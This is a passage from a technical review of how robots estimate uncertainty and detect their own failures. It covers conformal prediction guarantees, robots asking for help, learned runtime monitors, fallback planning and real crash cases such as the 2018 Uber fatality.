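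Setting the threshold for a miss rate of ε takes slightly more than 1/ε dangerous examples, so about 30 are enough for 5%. With 50 to 70 examples from real driving, the warning system stayed within its limit on missed alarms and gave false alarms in fewer than 1% of safe situations. The grasping system was less accurate at separating good cases from bad. With a limit of 5%, it missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. With a limit of 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%.

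Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The limit on missed alarms still held, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of good grasps. Meeting the limit is therefore no evidence that a score is good, since a bad score leads to more false alarms rather than more missed ones.

Guaranteeing a very low miss rate takes many recorded examples of danger. Luo and colleagues proved that if a warning depends only on how a new score ranks among those of T dangerous examples, and the miss rate is limited to ε, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 50 examples and a limit of one miss in 1,000, the system would raise false alarms in at least about 95% of safe cases. A useful system with that limit would need around 1,000 dangerous examples. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*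 that failures can be unsafe and costly to collect on real robots.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates a quadcopter's warning system on 25 unsafe flights. With that many flights, the lowest limit it can guarantee on the miss rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. Using safe flights as well reduced false alarms without raising that limit.

Whether a miss rate of 3.8% or 5% is acceptable depends on how often the robot encounters danger. Suppose a robot does 50 tasks a day and one task in 1,000 is dangerous. At 5%, it would miss a danger about every 400 days, and a fleet of 100 such robots would miss one about every four days. The misses may also come in clusters, as Luo and colleagues warn, because the guarantee doesn't require them to be independent.

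One paper looked for clustering in driving data and concluded that it was not a serious concern, because the miss rate varied little between random test sets. But at a target miss rate of 4%, the reported variance of 0.0019 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so a single test set could easily have had twice the intended rate.

### Safe on average

Both kinds of guarantee apply to all cases taken together, not to each type of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. A method that is always right about the larger group and always wrong about the smaller one still satisfies a 90% guarantee. For a robot, the smaller group could be people in wheelchairs, or everyone it meets after dark.

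Engineers can calibrate each group separately if they know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each. To limit missed alarms to 5% both by day and by night, they need at least 20 or so dangerous examples from each. They can't keep dividing the data until the guarantee covers every individual input, which Angelopoulos and Bates note is impossible in general.

The guarantee doesn't cover the unfamiliar inputs that the alarm is meant to catch, because they aren't exchangeable with the recorded cases. The alarm may still go off for such an input, but that depends on whether the score happens to rise.

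### Asking when several answers remain

Conformal prediction can also produce a list of plausible answers. The score of a recorded case is then 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct answer. If q is the threshold calculated from these scores, the list for a new input contains every answer to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 1 − q. For inputs like the recorded ones, the list includes the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε. A robot can act if the list contains one answer and ask a person if it contains several.

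The error rate when the robot acts alone is usually not ε. For two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, give it as

(ε − P(empty list)) / P(one answer)

A list with both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors fall on the shorter lists. If ε is 5%, and half the lists contain one answer while the other half contain both, the robot will be wrong in 10% of the cases where it acts without asking.

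KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, is a well-known robotic use of such lists. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Robots That Ask For Help* as the first use of conformal prediction in language-based planning, though others had already applied the method to robots. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, proposes four possible actions, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo removes those below a threshold calculated from 400 labelled examples. If more than one option remains, the robot asks the person to choose.

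For tasks with several steps, the researchers scored each recorded task by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. They also tightened the threshold to allow for an unlucky set of examples, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of the sets they might have collected.

"Robots That Ask For Help" tests KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans, and on a robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%. The paper compares KnowNo with never asking for help and with "simple sets", which add options until the model's own probabilities for them reach a chosen total.

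| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple sets | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Simple sets | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |

With KnowNo, the robot met both targets for correct plans and asked for help less often than it did with simple sets. But it still needed a person in two thirds of the kitchen tasks and nearly all the sorting tasks. These rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions might ask less often.

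The robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, despite the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out. It also assumes the person answers correctly and the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. If a classifier labeled the metal bowl as plastic with high confidence, KnowNo could put it in the microwave without asking.

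The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the language model is. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain option letters, KnowNo still chose the correct plan 87% of the time in the kitchen scenarios by asking for help 86% of the time.

Later systems keep the basic method. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for such lists and also calibrates on the worst step of each mission. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that tries to distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks.

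*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions or answers "none of the above". If several options remain after calibration, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and show it what to do.

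With 80 calibration examples and a target of 85%, the lists contained the right options at about the intended rate. On ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, a difference of only three trials in 20. In a task with a cup, a person had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16% when the robot asked for help whenever an ensemble disagreed about how to move. In a harder task with a block, the figures were 5% and 26%. An ensemble can produce different grasps for a cup that would all work, so its disagreement is a poor guide to when the robot needs help.

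After the robot learned from these interventions, the researchers had to recalibrate, because its movements had changed. A robot that keeps learning would need new labelled examples after every such update. (Guarantees for robots that learn continually from a mentor rest on a different kind of proof.)

### When conditions change

A change in the inputs can break the guarantee on false alarms even if it causes no classification errors. If snow raises the uncertainty score on images that the classifier still gets right, the false alarm rate will exceed α. Römer and colleagues note that a shift in the inputs is not by itself a reliable sign of failure for modern general-purpose robot controllers. They instead measured disagreement within a small ensemble of controllers, and detected failures 8 percentage points more accurately than existing methods.

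If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the recorded runs. Suppose half of those runs took place in rain, but the robot will now work in rain 90% of the time. Each rainy run then counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each dry run 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that this restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relationship between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed. Reweighting can't prepare the robot for snow if none of the recorded runs had any.

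For gradual change, engineers can calculate the threshold from recent cases only, or give older cases less weight. Angelopoulos and Bates give a limit on how far the error rate can then rise above α:

2 Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of past case i, and the weights add up to slightly less than 1. dᵢ measures how much conditions have changed since that case, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). If every dᵢ is 0.02, an intended error rate of 10% could rise to about 14%. After a sudden change, dᵢ can be close to 1, and the formula guarantees nothing. Engineers never know the dᵢ values exactly, so they have to choose the weights by judging how fast conditions are changing.

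Using only recent runs also leaves less data for setting the threshold. A threshold based on the last 20 runs adapts quickly but can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 4.8%. One based on the last 1,000 runs could guarantee a lower rate, but a robot doing 50 tasks a day would still be using scores from nearly three weeks ago.

A threshold that keeps adapting can also hide a slow fault. If a camera lens gradually fogs up and the scores rise a little every day, the recent runs will include the fogged images, and the threshold will rise too. To prevent this, someone has to check that the recent runs were normal.

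Limiting wrong answers over time requires even more feedback. In an example by Angelopoulos and Bates, a program forecasts temperatures and updates its threshold as the true temperatures come in. A robot working alone usually gets no such correction. If it confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a post but happens not to hit them, it logs the run as a success.

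## Can a separate monitor predict failures better than the classifier itself?

A runtime monitor is a component separate from the classifier or controller that checks for failures while the robot works. Engineers can build one to detect unfamiliar inputs or to predict mistakes, and a monitor that does one well may do the other badly. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scenes and gets 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 870 of the 900 familiar ones right. A monitor that detected unfamiliar inputs perfectly would flag only the 100 unfamiliar scenes, including the 80 the classifier got right, and would miss 30 of the classifier's 50 mistakes.

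False alarms are a problem for robots. Römer and colleagues tested two monitors that detect unfamiliar observations, and these raised alarms on 42% and 46% of the runs in which the robot succeeded. The tests included a robot arm working with new objects, such as fruit or a pan in the background. A pan on the table may be new to the robot but not prevent it from stacking bowls.

The classifier's own confidence is hard to beat as a predictor of mistakes on familiar inputs. Hofman and colleagues found that few methods did better than a single ordinary network at setting aside the inputs it was likely to get wrong. To improve on that, a separate monitor needs information that the classifier lacks, and the obvious source is a record of the classifier's past errors. A robot working alone usually can't tell when it was wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to collect that record without a person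 labelling images.

### Learning from a better sensor

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built a monitor for a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward-facing camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distance to the trees, and its planner used these estimates to choose among 78 five-metre paths. To find out when the vision system was wrong, the researchers also recorded flights with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. For each image, they calculated the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly classed as safe or unsafe, treating the stereo result as the truth. This gave them 60,000 labelled images from summer and winter.

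They then trained a neural network as a monitor to predict failure from the images and the motion between frames, without using the vision system's output. Daftry and colleagues reasoned that it may be possible to recognise that an image is difficult, for example because it is overexposed, even when the correct answer cannot be found. Such a monitor can also raise an alarm before the vision system finishes.

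In one test, the researchers discarded the images that the monitor rated least reliable and measured the error in the remaining distance estimates. This worked better than discarding images based on the vision system's own uncertainty, which was the average variance of its distance estimates. They repeated the test with two other ways of estimating distance. The uncertainty of a method with large errors was close to useless, but the monitor still worked well.

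When the monitor raised an alarm in flight, the drone moved for three seconds without turning, because sudden rotation was known to cause failures. With the monitor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to prevent a crash, significantly further than without it. At 1.5 metres per second, that is about 11 minutes, so a drone working alone for a day would still crash many times.

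The monitor in *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) also predicts where in the image a mistake will occur and what kind. A wheeled robot used two ordinary cameras to find obstacles, while a depth sensor supplied the correct answer. Comparing the two gave one of four outcomes for each point on the floor ahead: an obstacle found, an obstacle missed, clear floor recognised, or clear floor mistaken for an obstacle. A network learned to predict the outcome from the patch of image around the point. The training and test data came from 1.4 kilometres of driving indoors and outdoors. Only a few robots in a fleet would need the depth sensor, since the others could use the trained monitor without it.

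The monitor estimated its own uncertainty by running each patch through the network 20 times with dropout. When the researchers excluded the most uncertain 30% of cases, it predicted the outcome with over 96% accuracy, averaged over the four outcomes, a 6% improvement on using all the cases. But a robot can't ignore 30% of the floor in front of it, so it has to treat those points as blocked or look again. Many of the excluded cases were points that the vision system had judged correctly, because they included roughly the same share of each outcome.

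Most of the errors that the monitor learned to predict came from reflections, glare and dark stripes at the bottom of walls. Rabiee and Biswas also trained the monitor for a second obstacle detector. In one scene, a reflection on the floor misled both detectors, but a blank wall misled only the first, and the monitor predicted this correctly. So it had learned each detector's own faults as well as which images are generally difficult.

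A monitor trained this way lacks good training data for conditions in which the sensor that supplies its labels works poorly. The depth sensor in this study worked poorly in sunlight, so the researchers could train outdoors only when there was little sun. The training data would therefore have included few examples of glare from strong sun.

### Remembering where the detector failed

A robot that repeats the same route can also predict errors from its location. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) recorded how well a car's pedestrian detector had worked at each place on earlier drives. A detector that has always mistaken a particular bicycle rack for a person, for example, will probably do so again on the next drive.

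The record gives a probability distribution for the detector's success rate θ at each place. Before the first visit, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k correct results out of n, the probability density is proportional to

θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k)

The car counts the detector as failing at a place if θ is below a threshold τ. Let f be the probability that θ < τ, and suppose driving with a failing detector is L times as bad as handing control to a person needlessly. By the same reasoning as in the stop-or-go example, the car should hand over control when f > 1/(1 + L).

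Suppose τ is 0.6 and the detector has been right three times out of four at some junction. Then f is 0.34. The car drives itself if L = 1, because the limit is 0.5, but hands over control if L = 3, because the limit falls to 0.25. At a place it has never visited, f is 0.6 and the car hands over in both cases. But this caution depends on the engineers' settings. With τ at 0.4 and L = 1, the car would drive itself through every new place.

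Gurău and colleagues tested the idea on 60 kilometres of driving in Milton Keynes, England, covering one route eight times over six months. They predicted the detector's performance on each drive from its results on the other seven, using the output of a laser-based detector as the correct answers. One version of the record used all earlier results from near the same place, while the other used only those from images that resembled the current view, so that results from a dark evening would count for less on a bright morning.

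The table shows what the published percentages imply for τ = 0.6 and L = 1. A frame is a single camera image, and it counts as wrong if the detector missed a pedestrian or reported one that wasn't there.

| Detector | Record used | Wrong frames on whole route | Share of route driven autonomously | Wrong frames on autonomous part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Place | 43% | 7% | 21% |
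| Support vector machine | Place and appearance | 43% | 41% | 30% |
| Neural network | Place | 51% | 17% | 41% |
| Neural network | Place and appearance | 51% | 33% | 43% |

Using the record, the car avoided some of the detector's mistakes, but many remained on the stretches it chose to drive. The improvement was small for the neural network, the detector that would matter more today. Some of that network's apparent mistakes were probably correct detections of pedestrians that the laser-based detector missed.

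The handovers were also too frequent to be practical. For the neural network at one setting, the decision changed every metre on average, but a person can need up to 15 seconds to take control and 40 seconds to steer steadily. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 200 metres in 15 seconds. The place-only version could help because it can mark difficult stretches before the trip begins.

Gurău and colleagues compared the record with always driving and always handing over, but not with the detector's own uncertainty. They thought a fair comparison would require altering both methods, because the detector's uncertainty applies to each possible pedestrian and the record applies to the whole image. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a separate monitor predicts failures better than the classifier's own score.

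### When the monitor has never seen the place either

A monitor trained on past errors is itself a learned model, so, like the classifier, it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) compared a separate monitor with a network's own uncertainty on such inputs. The network estimated distances from two camera views, and the monitor predicted which pixels' estimates would be wrong by more than a metre. The researchers trained the network and the monitor in a simulated city, then tested them on new drives there and in a simulated neighbourhood that neither had seen.

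| Method | F1 in the city | F1 in the new neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble without tuning | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The ensemble had a higher F1 than the monitor in both places, by a wider margin in the new neighbourhood. The monitor did better in both places on likelihood, which measures how well the predicted probabilities of failure match the errors that occur. The monitor also needs less computation.

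The ensemble did this well only after the researchers used errors on the training data to tune the amount of spread it assumed in each network's answers. Without this tuning, it flagged almost nothing in the new neighbourhood. The ensemble's own uncertainty therefore also depended on a record of errors, though the researchers used the record to set one number instead of training a second network.

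Together with the drone results, this suggests that the benefit of a separate monitor depends on what it replaces. The monitor clearly helped when the vision system had only a crude measure of its own uncertainty. It may detect failures little better than a well-tuned ensemble, but engineers could still use its probabilities to compare risks.

Rabiee and Biswas also tried an ensemble of three monitors, to see whether their disagreement would help in the new neighbourhood. The likelihood improved slightly, but F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.64. Adding monitors did not remove the problem of inputs that none of them had been trained on.

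There is little evidence from inputs very unlike the training data. The drone's monitor raised an alarm over open ground, which was not in its training data, but that flight had no stereo measurements to show whether the vision system would have failed. *IVOA* tested its dropout estimate on the same types of terrain as in training. A second simulated neighbourhood is new, but it still has streets and houses like the first.

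Rabiee and Biswas propose to keep collecting errors wherever the robots go. They find errors by comparing sensors and by checking whether estimates are consistent over time. As a robot moves, it views the same landmark from more angles and can locate it more accurately, so a later estimate shows how wrong an earlier one was. They used this second method to train a monitor for a robot that works out its position from camera images. The monitor predicted which details in an image were unreliable, such as the corners of the robot's own shadow, and the robot gave those details less weight.

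In tests drawn from more than seven kilometres of driving on a university campus, the monitor raised the average distance between losses of position from 357 to 621 metres. But on two simulated drives with fast turns, the robot lost its position more often with the monitor than without it, because rejecting unreliable details left too few others to replace them.

No person labelled the data, but the researchers still had to check the labels, so they used a laser scanner to confirm that the robot's later estimates of its movement were accurate. If the robot had been consistently wrong about its position, a check for consistency over time would have treated the mistake as correct. The monitor also needs retraining whenever engineers update the system it watches, because its training data records the old system's errors.

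### Robots whose networks generate movements

In many recent robots, one large network turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The network generates a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some of it before the network generates another. Because the network has no classes, an engineer can't calculate the entropy of class probabilities.

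A robot arm can often reach a cup equally well from the left or the right, so a wide spread of possible actions can be harmless. To find out whether the network has learned too little, researchers check whether several networks predict different ranges of suitable movements.

Many of these networks use flow matching. They start with random numbers x and turn them into an action chunk in small steps. At each step, the network calculates a velocity v, which depends on x, on the progress s from 0 to 1, and on what the robot currently observes. The update is

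x ← x + v(x, s) Δs

Römer and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. They then compare the two velocities at the same points along the way:

D = (1/N) Σ [s/(1 − s)] × |v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)|²

The researchers sum over N steps and average the result over several random starting points. The factor s/(1 − s) rises from 0.11 at s = 0.1 to 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the movement is nearly complete. The researchers derived the formula from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

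If both networks have learned the same mixture of left and right movements, their velocities agree at every point and D is zero. Their finished movements could still differ greatly, because one network might go left and the other right. In simulated household tasks, D at the start of a task had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.71 with how often the robot failed, depending on the network. The difference between finished movements had a correlation of −0.12 to 0.50.

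### Alarms without examples of failure

Several other monitors for these robots also don't need recorded failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called Sentinel, which has two parts. The first, STAC, compares consecutive action chunks, which overlap because the robot generates each new chunk before the previous one ends. Large differences in the overlap indicate erratic behaviour. The second uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, which could catch a robot that moves smoothly but achieves nothing.

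Other methods look for observations unlike those in successful runs. FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues (2025), estimates how common an observation is in successful runs. FIPER, by Römer's group, trains one network to match the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The match is good on familiar observations and tends to be poor on others. FIPER also computes a separate score from the entropy of the actions.

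Römer and colleagues compared velocity disagreement with scores from all three systems. They set each alarm threshold using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot arm. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing gives 50%. Velocity disagreement averaged 72%, compared with 64% for the best competitor, the FAIL-Detect score.

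Velocity disagreement's advantage came from fewer false alarms. It left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% for the FAIL-Detect score. If these percentages come from the same runs as the averages, velocity disagreement caught about 63% of failures and the FAIL-Detect score about 70%. A robot using velocity disagreement would stop needlessly much less often, but at these thresholds it would miss slightly more failures.

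On the real arm, two networks gave a balanced accuracy of 73% and added 89 milliseconds to each decision, while four gave 78% and added 251 milliseconds. A version that trained only one network and added random noise to its weights reached 68%. STAC and the action entropy score were 14 to 25 percentage points below that, or about as good as guessing. The comparison left out Sentinel's check on progress, so these results don't show how well Sentinel as a whole performs.

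Labelled failures might help further, where collecting them is practical. Römer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which the internal features of such networks separated successful runs from failed ones across tasks, so a small classifier could learn the difference.

### Estimating uncertainty from a single network

Fine-tuning and storing extra copies of a very large network takes a lot of computation and memory. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates uncertainty from one trained network. It starts with a last-layer Laplace approximation and calculates how uncertainty about the final layer's weights affects the finished action chunk.

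An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the network's weights as independent of the partly finished movement. Suppose a network takes T steps and makes an error of about 1/T at each step. If the errors were independent, their variances would add up to T × (1/T)² = 1/T, so doubling the number of steps would halve the variance. But the network uses the same weights at every step, so its errors tend to go in the same direction and can add up to a total error of 1, with a variance of 1, however many steps there are. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that BayesDiff's estimate shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. Their method avoids this by tracking how the movement depends on the weights.

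The researchers also had to deal with a form of feature collapse. In ten simulated tasks, they made the instructions vaguer, for example by changing "Put the canned food in the grey bin" to "Put away cans". With the ordinary last layer, the uncertainty estimates hardly changed. That layer receives features used to predict movement, which may omit other details of what the robot saw or was told. When the researchers added the network's image and language features to the calculation, the estimates from all but one of the tested methods rose as the instructions became vaguer.

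They then tested failure detection on nine simulated household tasks in which the robot succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. With thresholds set from 20 successful runs per task, their method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.794, compared with 0.770 for the best existing single-network method using the ordinary last layer. On three other simulated tasks, where training two networks was practical, the pair did better than the new method, reaching 0.831 compared with 0.773.

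### What these figures would mean on an unattended robot

A balanced accuracy of 0.794 doesn't directly tell us how many failures the monitor caught, but the study's other results allow an estimate. It also reports a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.643, which gives less credit for late alarms:

½ [share of successes unflagged + share of failures caught × (1 − delay)]

The average delay was 0.474, measured as the time of the alarm divided by the maximum episode length, over the failures that the monitor caught. Balanced accuracy is the same formula with no delay, so the monitor caught roughly 2 × (0.794 − 0.643)/0.474, or 64%, of failures. It must then have raised false alarms on about 5% of successful runs. These estimates use averages over nine tasks, so the figures for any one task could be quite different.

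The table assumes these rates hold for a robot that does 50 tasks a day. It compares a robot that fails half the time, as in the test, with one that fails 2% of the time.

| | Fails 50% of tasks | Fails 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 25 | 1 |
| Failures caught per day | 16 | 0.64 |
| Failures missed per day | 9 | 0.36 |
| False alarms per day | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The better robot would have an undetected failure about every three days. About four in five of its alarms would be false, and a person answering them would soon notice this. The monitor is no worse than before, but the robot fails less often, so there are fewer failures to detect and more successes that can trigger false alarms.

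The alarms may also come too late. The average alarm on a caught failure came after about 190 steps, in runs that could last up to 400. This could be soon enough for a robot that is stuck in front of a drawer, but not for one that has already knocked over a glass. The researchers scored recordings of completed runs, so we can't tell from this test how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

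The calculation is also slow. It took 1.85 seconds per decision on a powerful graphics processor, and a run could include 80 decisions, or nearly two and a half minutes of calculation. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues consider the delay justified where a missed failure would do more harm than a slower decision. A robot arm can often pause between movements, but a car in traffic can't wait two seconds to check whether its next action is safe.

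## What should a robot do when it is uncertain?

An alarm protects people only if the robot has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. Suppose a hazard comes into view at a distance D while the robot is moving at speed v. If the robot takes t seconds to raise the alarm and apply the brakes, and then slows down at a rate a, it stops in time only if

D > v t + v²/(2a)

A car that brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, plus 14 metres for every second of delay before braking. From 110 km/h it needs 67 metres, plus 31 for every second of delay.

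### An alarm that came after the impact

*Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measured this delay on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. The robot drove toward an obstacle 70 centimetres away. A neural network scored how much each camera image differed from images of a clear lane, and a high score triggered an emergency stop.

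The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs and hit the obstacle in the other five. In all 40, the camera captured at least one image with a score above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle. In the five collisions, the network finished processing that image only after the impact. An AUROC calculated from the recorded images would count these five as successes.

The network usually took about 0.54 seconds per image, but its last run before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. The robot's operating system didn't guarantee that the network would finish by any deadline. The network also skipped every image that arrived while it was busy. If an obstacle appeared just after a run had started, the robot had to wait for that run and the next one to finish, which took about 1.1 seconds at the usual speed.

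Yuhas and colleagues calculated that a lower threshold would have stopped the robot further from the obstacle, but would also have stopped it more often when nothing was close. Their threshold was already so low that a fifth of the familiar images they used to set it scored higher.

*Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a later Duckiebot with an operating system modified for real-time work. Its detector always responded within 0.8 seconds, and the robot stopped in time when the researchers dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. Although 0.8 seconds is longer than the earlier detector's usual response time, having a limit is more useful for safety because engineers can choose a speed at which the robot can always stop in time.

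### What each response needs

A robot can do several things after an alarm, and each depends on something that may be missing.

| Response | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Room to brake and a safe place to stand | Fast traffic |
| Slow down | An alarm while the hazard is still some way off | A hazard that raises no alarm |
| Look again | A new view that contains new information | Thick fog |
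| Switch to a simpler controller | Sensors and software that don't share the fault | A fault that affects both controllers |
| Ask a person | A connection, a free operator and a safe way to wait | Many robots asking at once |

Stopping suits a slow robot indoors. *GONet* (2018) describes a camera-based emergency stop that can keep such a robot from hitting things or falling down stairs. Stopping on a motorway can do far more harm than the small penalty in the stop-or-go rule allows for. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped completely in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Driver assistance was on in both cars, but Tesla redacted its account of each crash in the public reports, so we can't tell whether an uncertainty alarm contributed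 to the stops.

Slowing down is a milder response that shortens both parts of the stopping distance. At half the speed, a car travels half as far during the delay before braking and needs a quarter of the distance to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) applied a similar idea in simulation, where a robot was safer when it avoided pedestrians more cautiously if they were unlike those in its training data.

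Unlike an aeroplane, a drone that can hover can stop in mid-air to look again. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), a drone that finds only narrow gaps ahead may stop and turn on the spot until it finds a safe direction.

Taking its second-best option is also unlikely to keep the robot safe. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested this with simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Their networks score each possible movement, and in only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions did a safe movement score within ten points of the chosen one. The networks' outputs also predicted collisions poorly, with AUROCs from 0.30 to 0.67, while measurements of the distance to nearby surfaces reached 0.76 to 0.83 on one set of routes. A fallback that uses those measurements would therefore have better information than one that uses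 the network's scores.

### Driving cautiously in unfamiliar places

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built a robot that drives more cautiously when its surroundings look unfamiliar. In familiar surroundings, a neural network estimates from camera images how fast the robot can safely go. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained only on familiar images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. When the reconstruction error is large, the robot stops using the first network and reverts to a safe behaviour that needs no training.

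With the network, the robot drove 50% faster in familiar kinds of places than with the safe behaviour alone. It could also collect images while driving cautiously and use them to train the network further, so that a new kind of place became familiar. Richter's thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, reports that such a system can start with no training.

A false alarm only slows this robot down, so its engineers can set a low threshold. If false alarms made it drive cautiously over a fifth of a familiar route, for example, it would still be 36% faster than if it drove cautiously the whole way. But if the autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar scene well, the robot keeps relying on the network at full speed.

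### Planning so that a way out stays open

Richter and Roy's robot had a safe behaviour available wherever it was, but a delivery drone that navigates by camera may not have one. If the camera system fails over a busy road, landing immediately would put the drone in traffic, and without the camera it can't find its way to a safer place to land.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) deals with this by restricting what the robot does before anything goes wrong. The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Engineers also define a recovery set X_R, the set of states in which the robot can remain safe without its camera system. For the drone, X_R could contain every state in which it has landed in a field.

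At each step, the robot makes two plans. One continues the task. The other is a fallback that uses only the sensors that will still work if the camera system fails. Let X be the set of all safe states, and R(k) the set of all states the robot could be in after k steps of the fallback, allowing for wind and ordinary measurement errors. The fallback must satisfy

R(k) ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T, and R(T+1) ⊆ X_R

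so every possible path stays safe and ends in the recovery set. Both plans must also begin with the same action. The robot can therefore take that action without committing itself to either plan. If the alarm sounds at the next step, it carries out the rest of the fallback it has already calculated. If not, it makes two new plans.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road, and it could land safely on either side but not on the road. With this method, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only after finding a plan that would take it safely to the far side if its vision failed. A drone that looked for a fallback only after the failure crash-landed on the road. The test used a perfect alarm for vision failures, so only the planning could cause a crash.

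They tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and its 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings. During the tests, rain, snow or darkness could spoil the estimates. The fallback was to brake to a stop. As in Richter and Roy's work, the score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They used conformal prediction to set the threshold from 100 runs.

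Over 900 further runs, the share of missed alarms stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. With a limit as low as 5%, there were almost no false alarms. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the alarm, it would have left the runway in over 80% of the runs that the alarm stopped.

The guarantee applies to each run in which the camera system fails:

P(missed alarm) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + shift

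The engineers choose δ, and n is the number of recorded failures. The last term measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much conditions have changed since the recordings. If it grew to 0.2, an alarm limited to missing 5% of failures under unchanged conditions could miss up to 25%. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can't calculate this term tightly without further assumptions.

The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm, so an aircraft that stops on a runway has to wait for someone to move it. A recovery set is safe only against the dangers its designers included, and the simulation didn't include another aircraft trying to land on that runway.

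### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. At 40 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in that time, and it can stop within about 23 metres if it brakes hard. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

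*Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the software reset its tracking every time the label changed. A program needs at least two positions to work out how something is moving. Each reset discarded her earlier positions, so the software lost the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes the same conclusion from a document that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released during its investigation.

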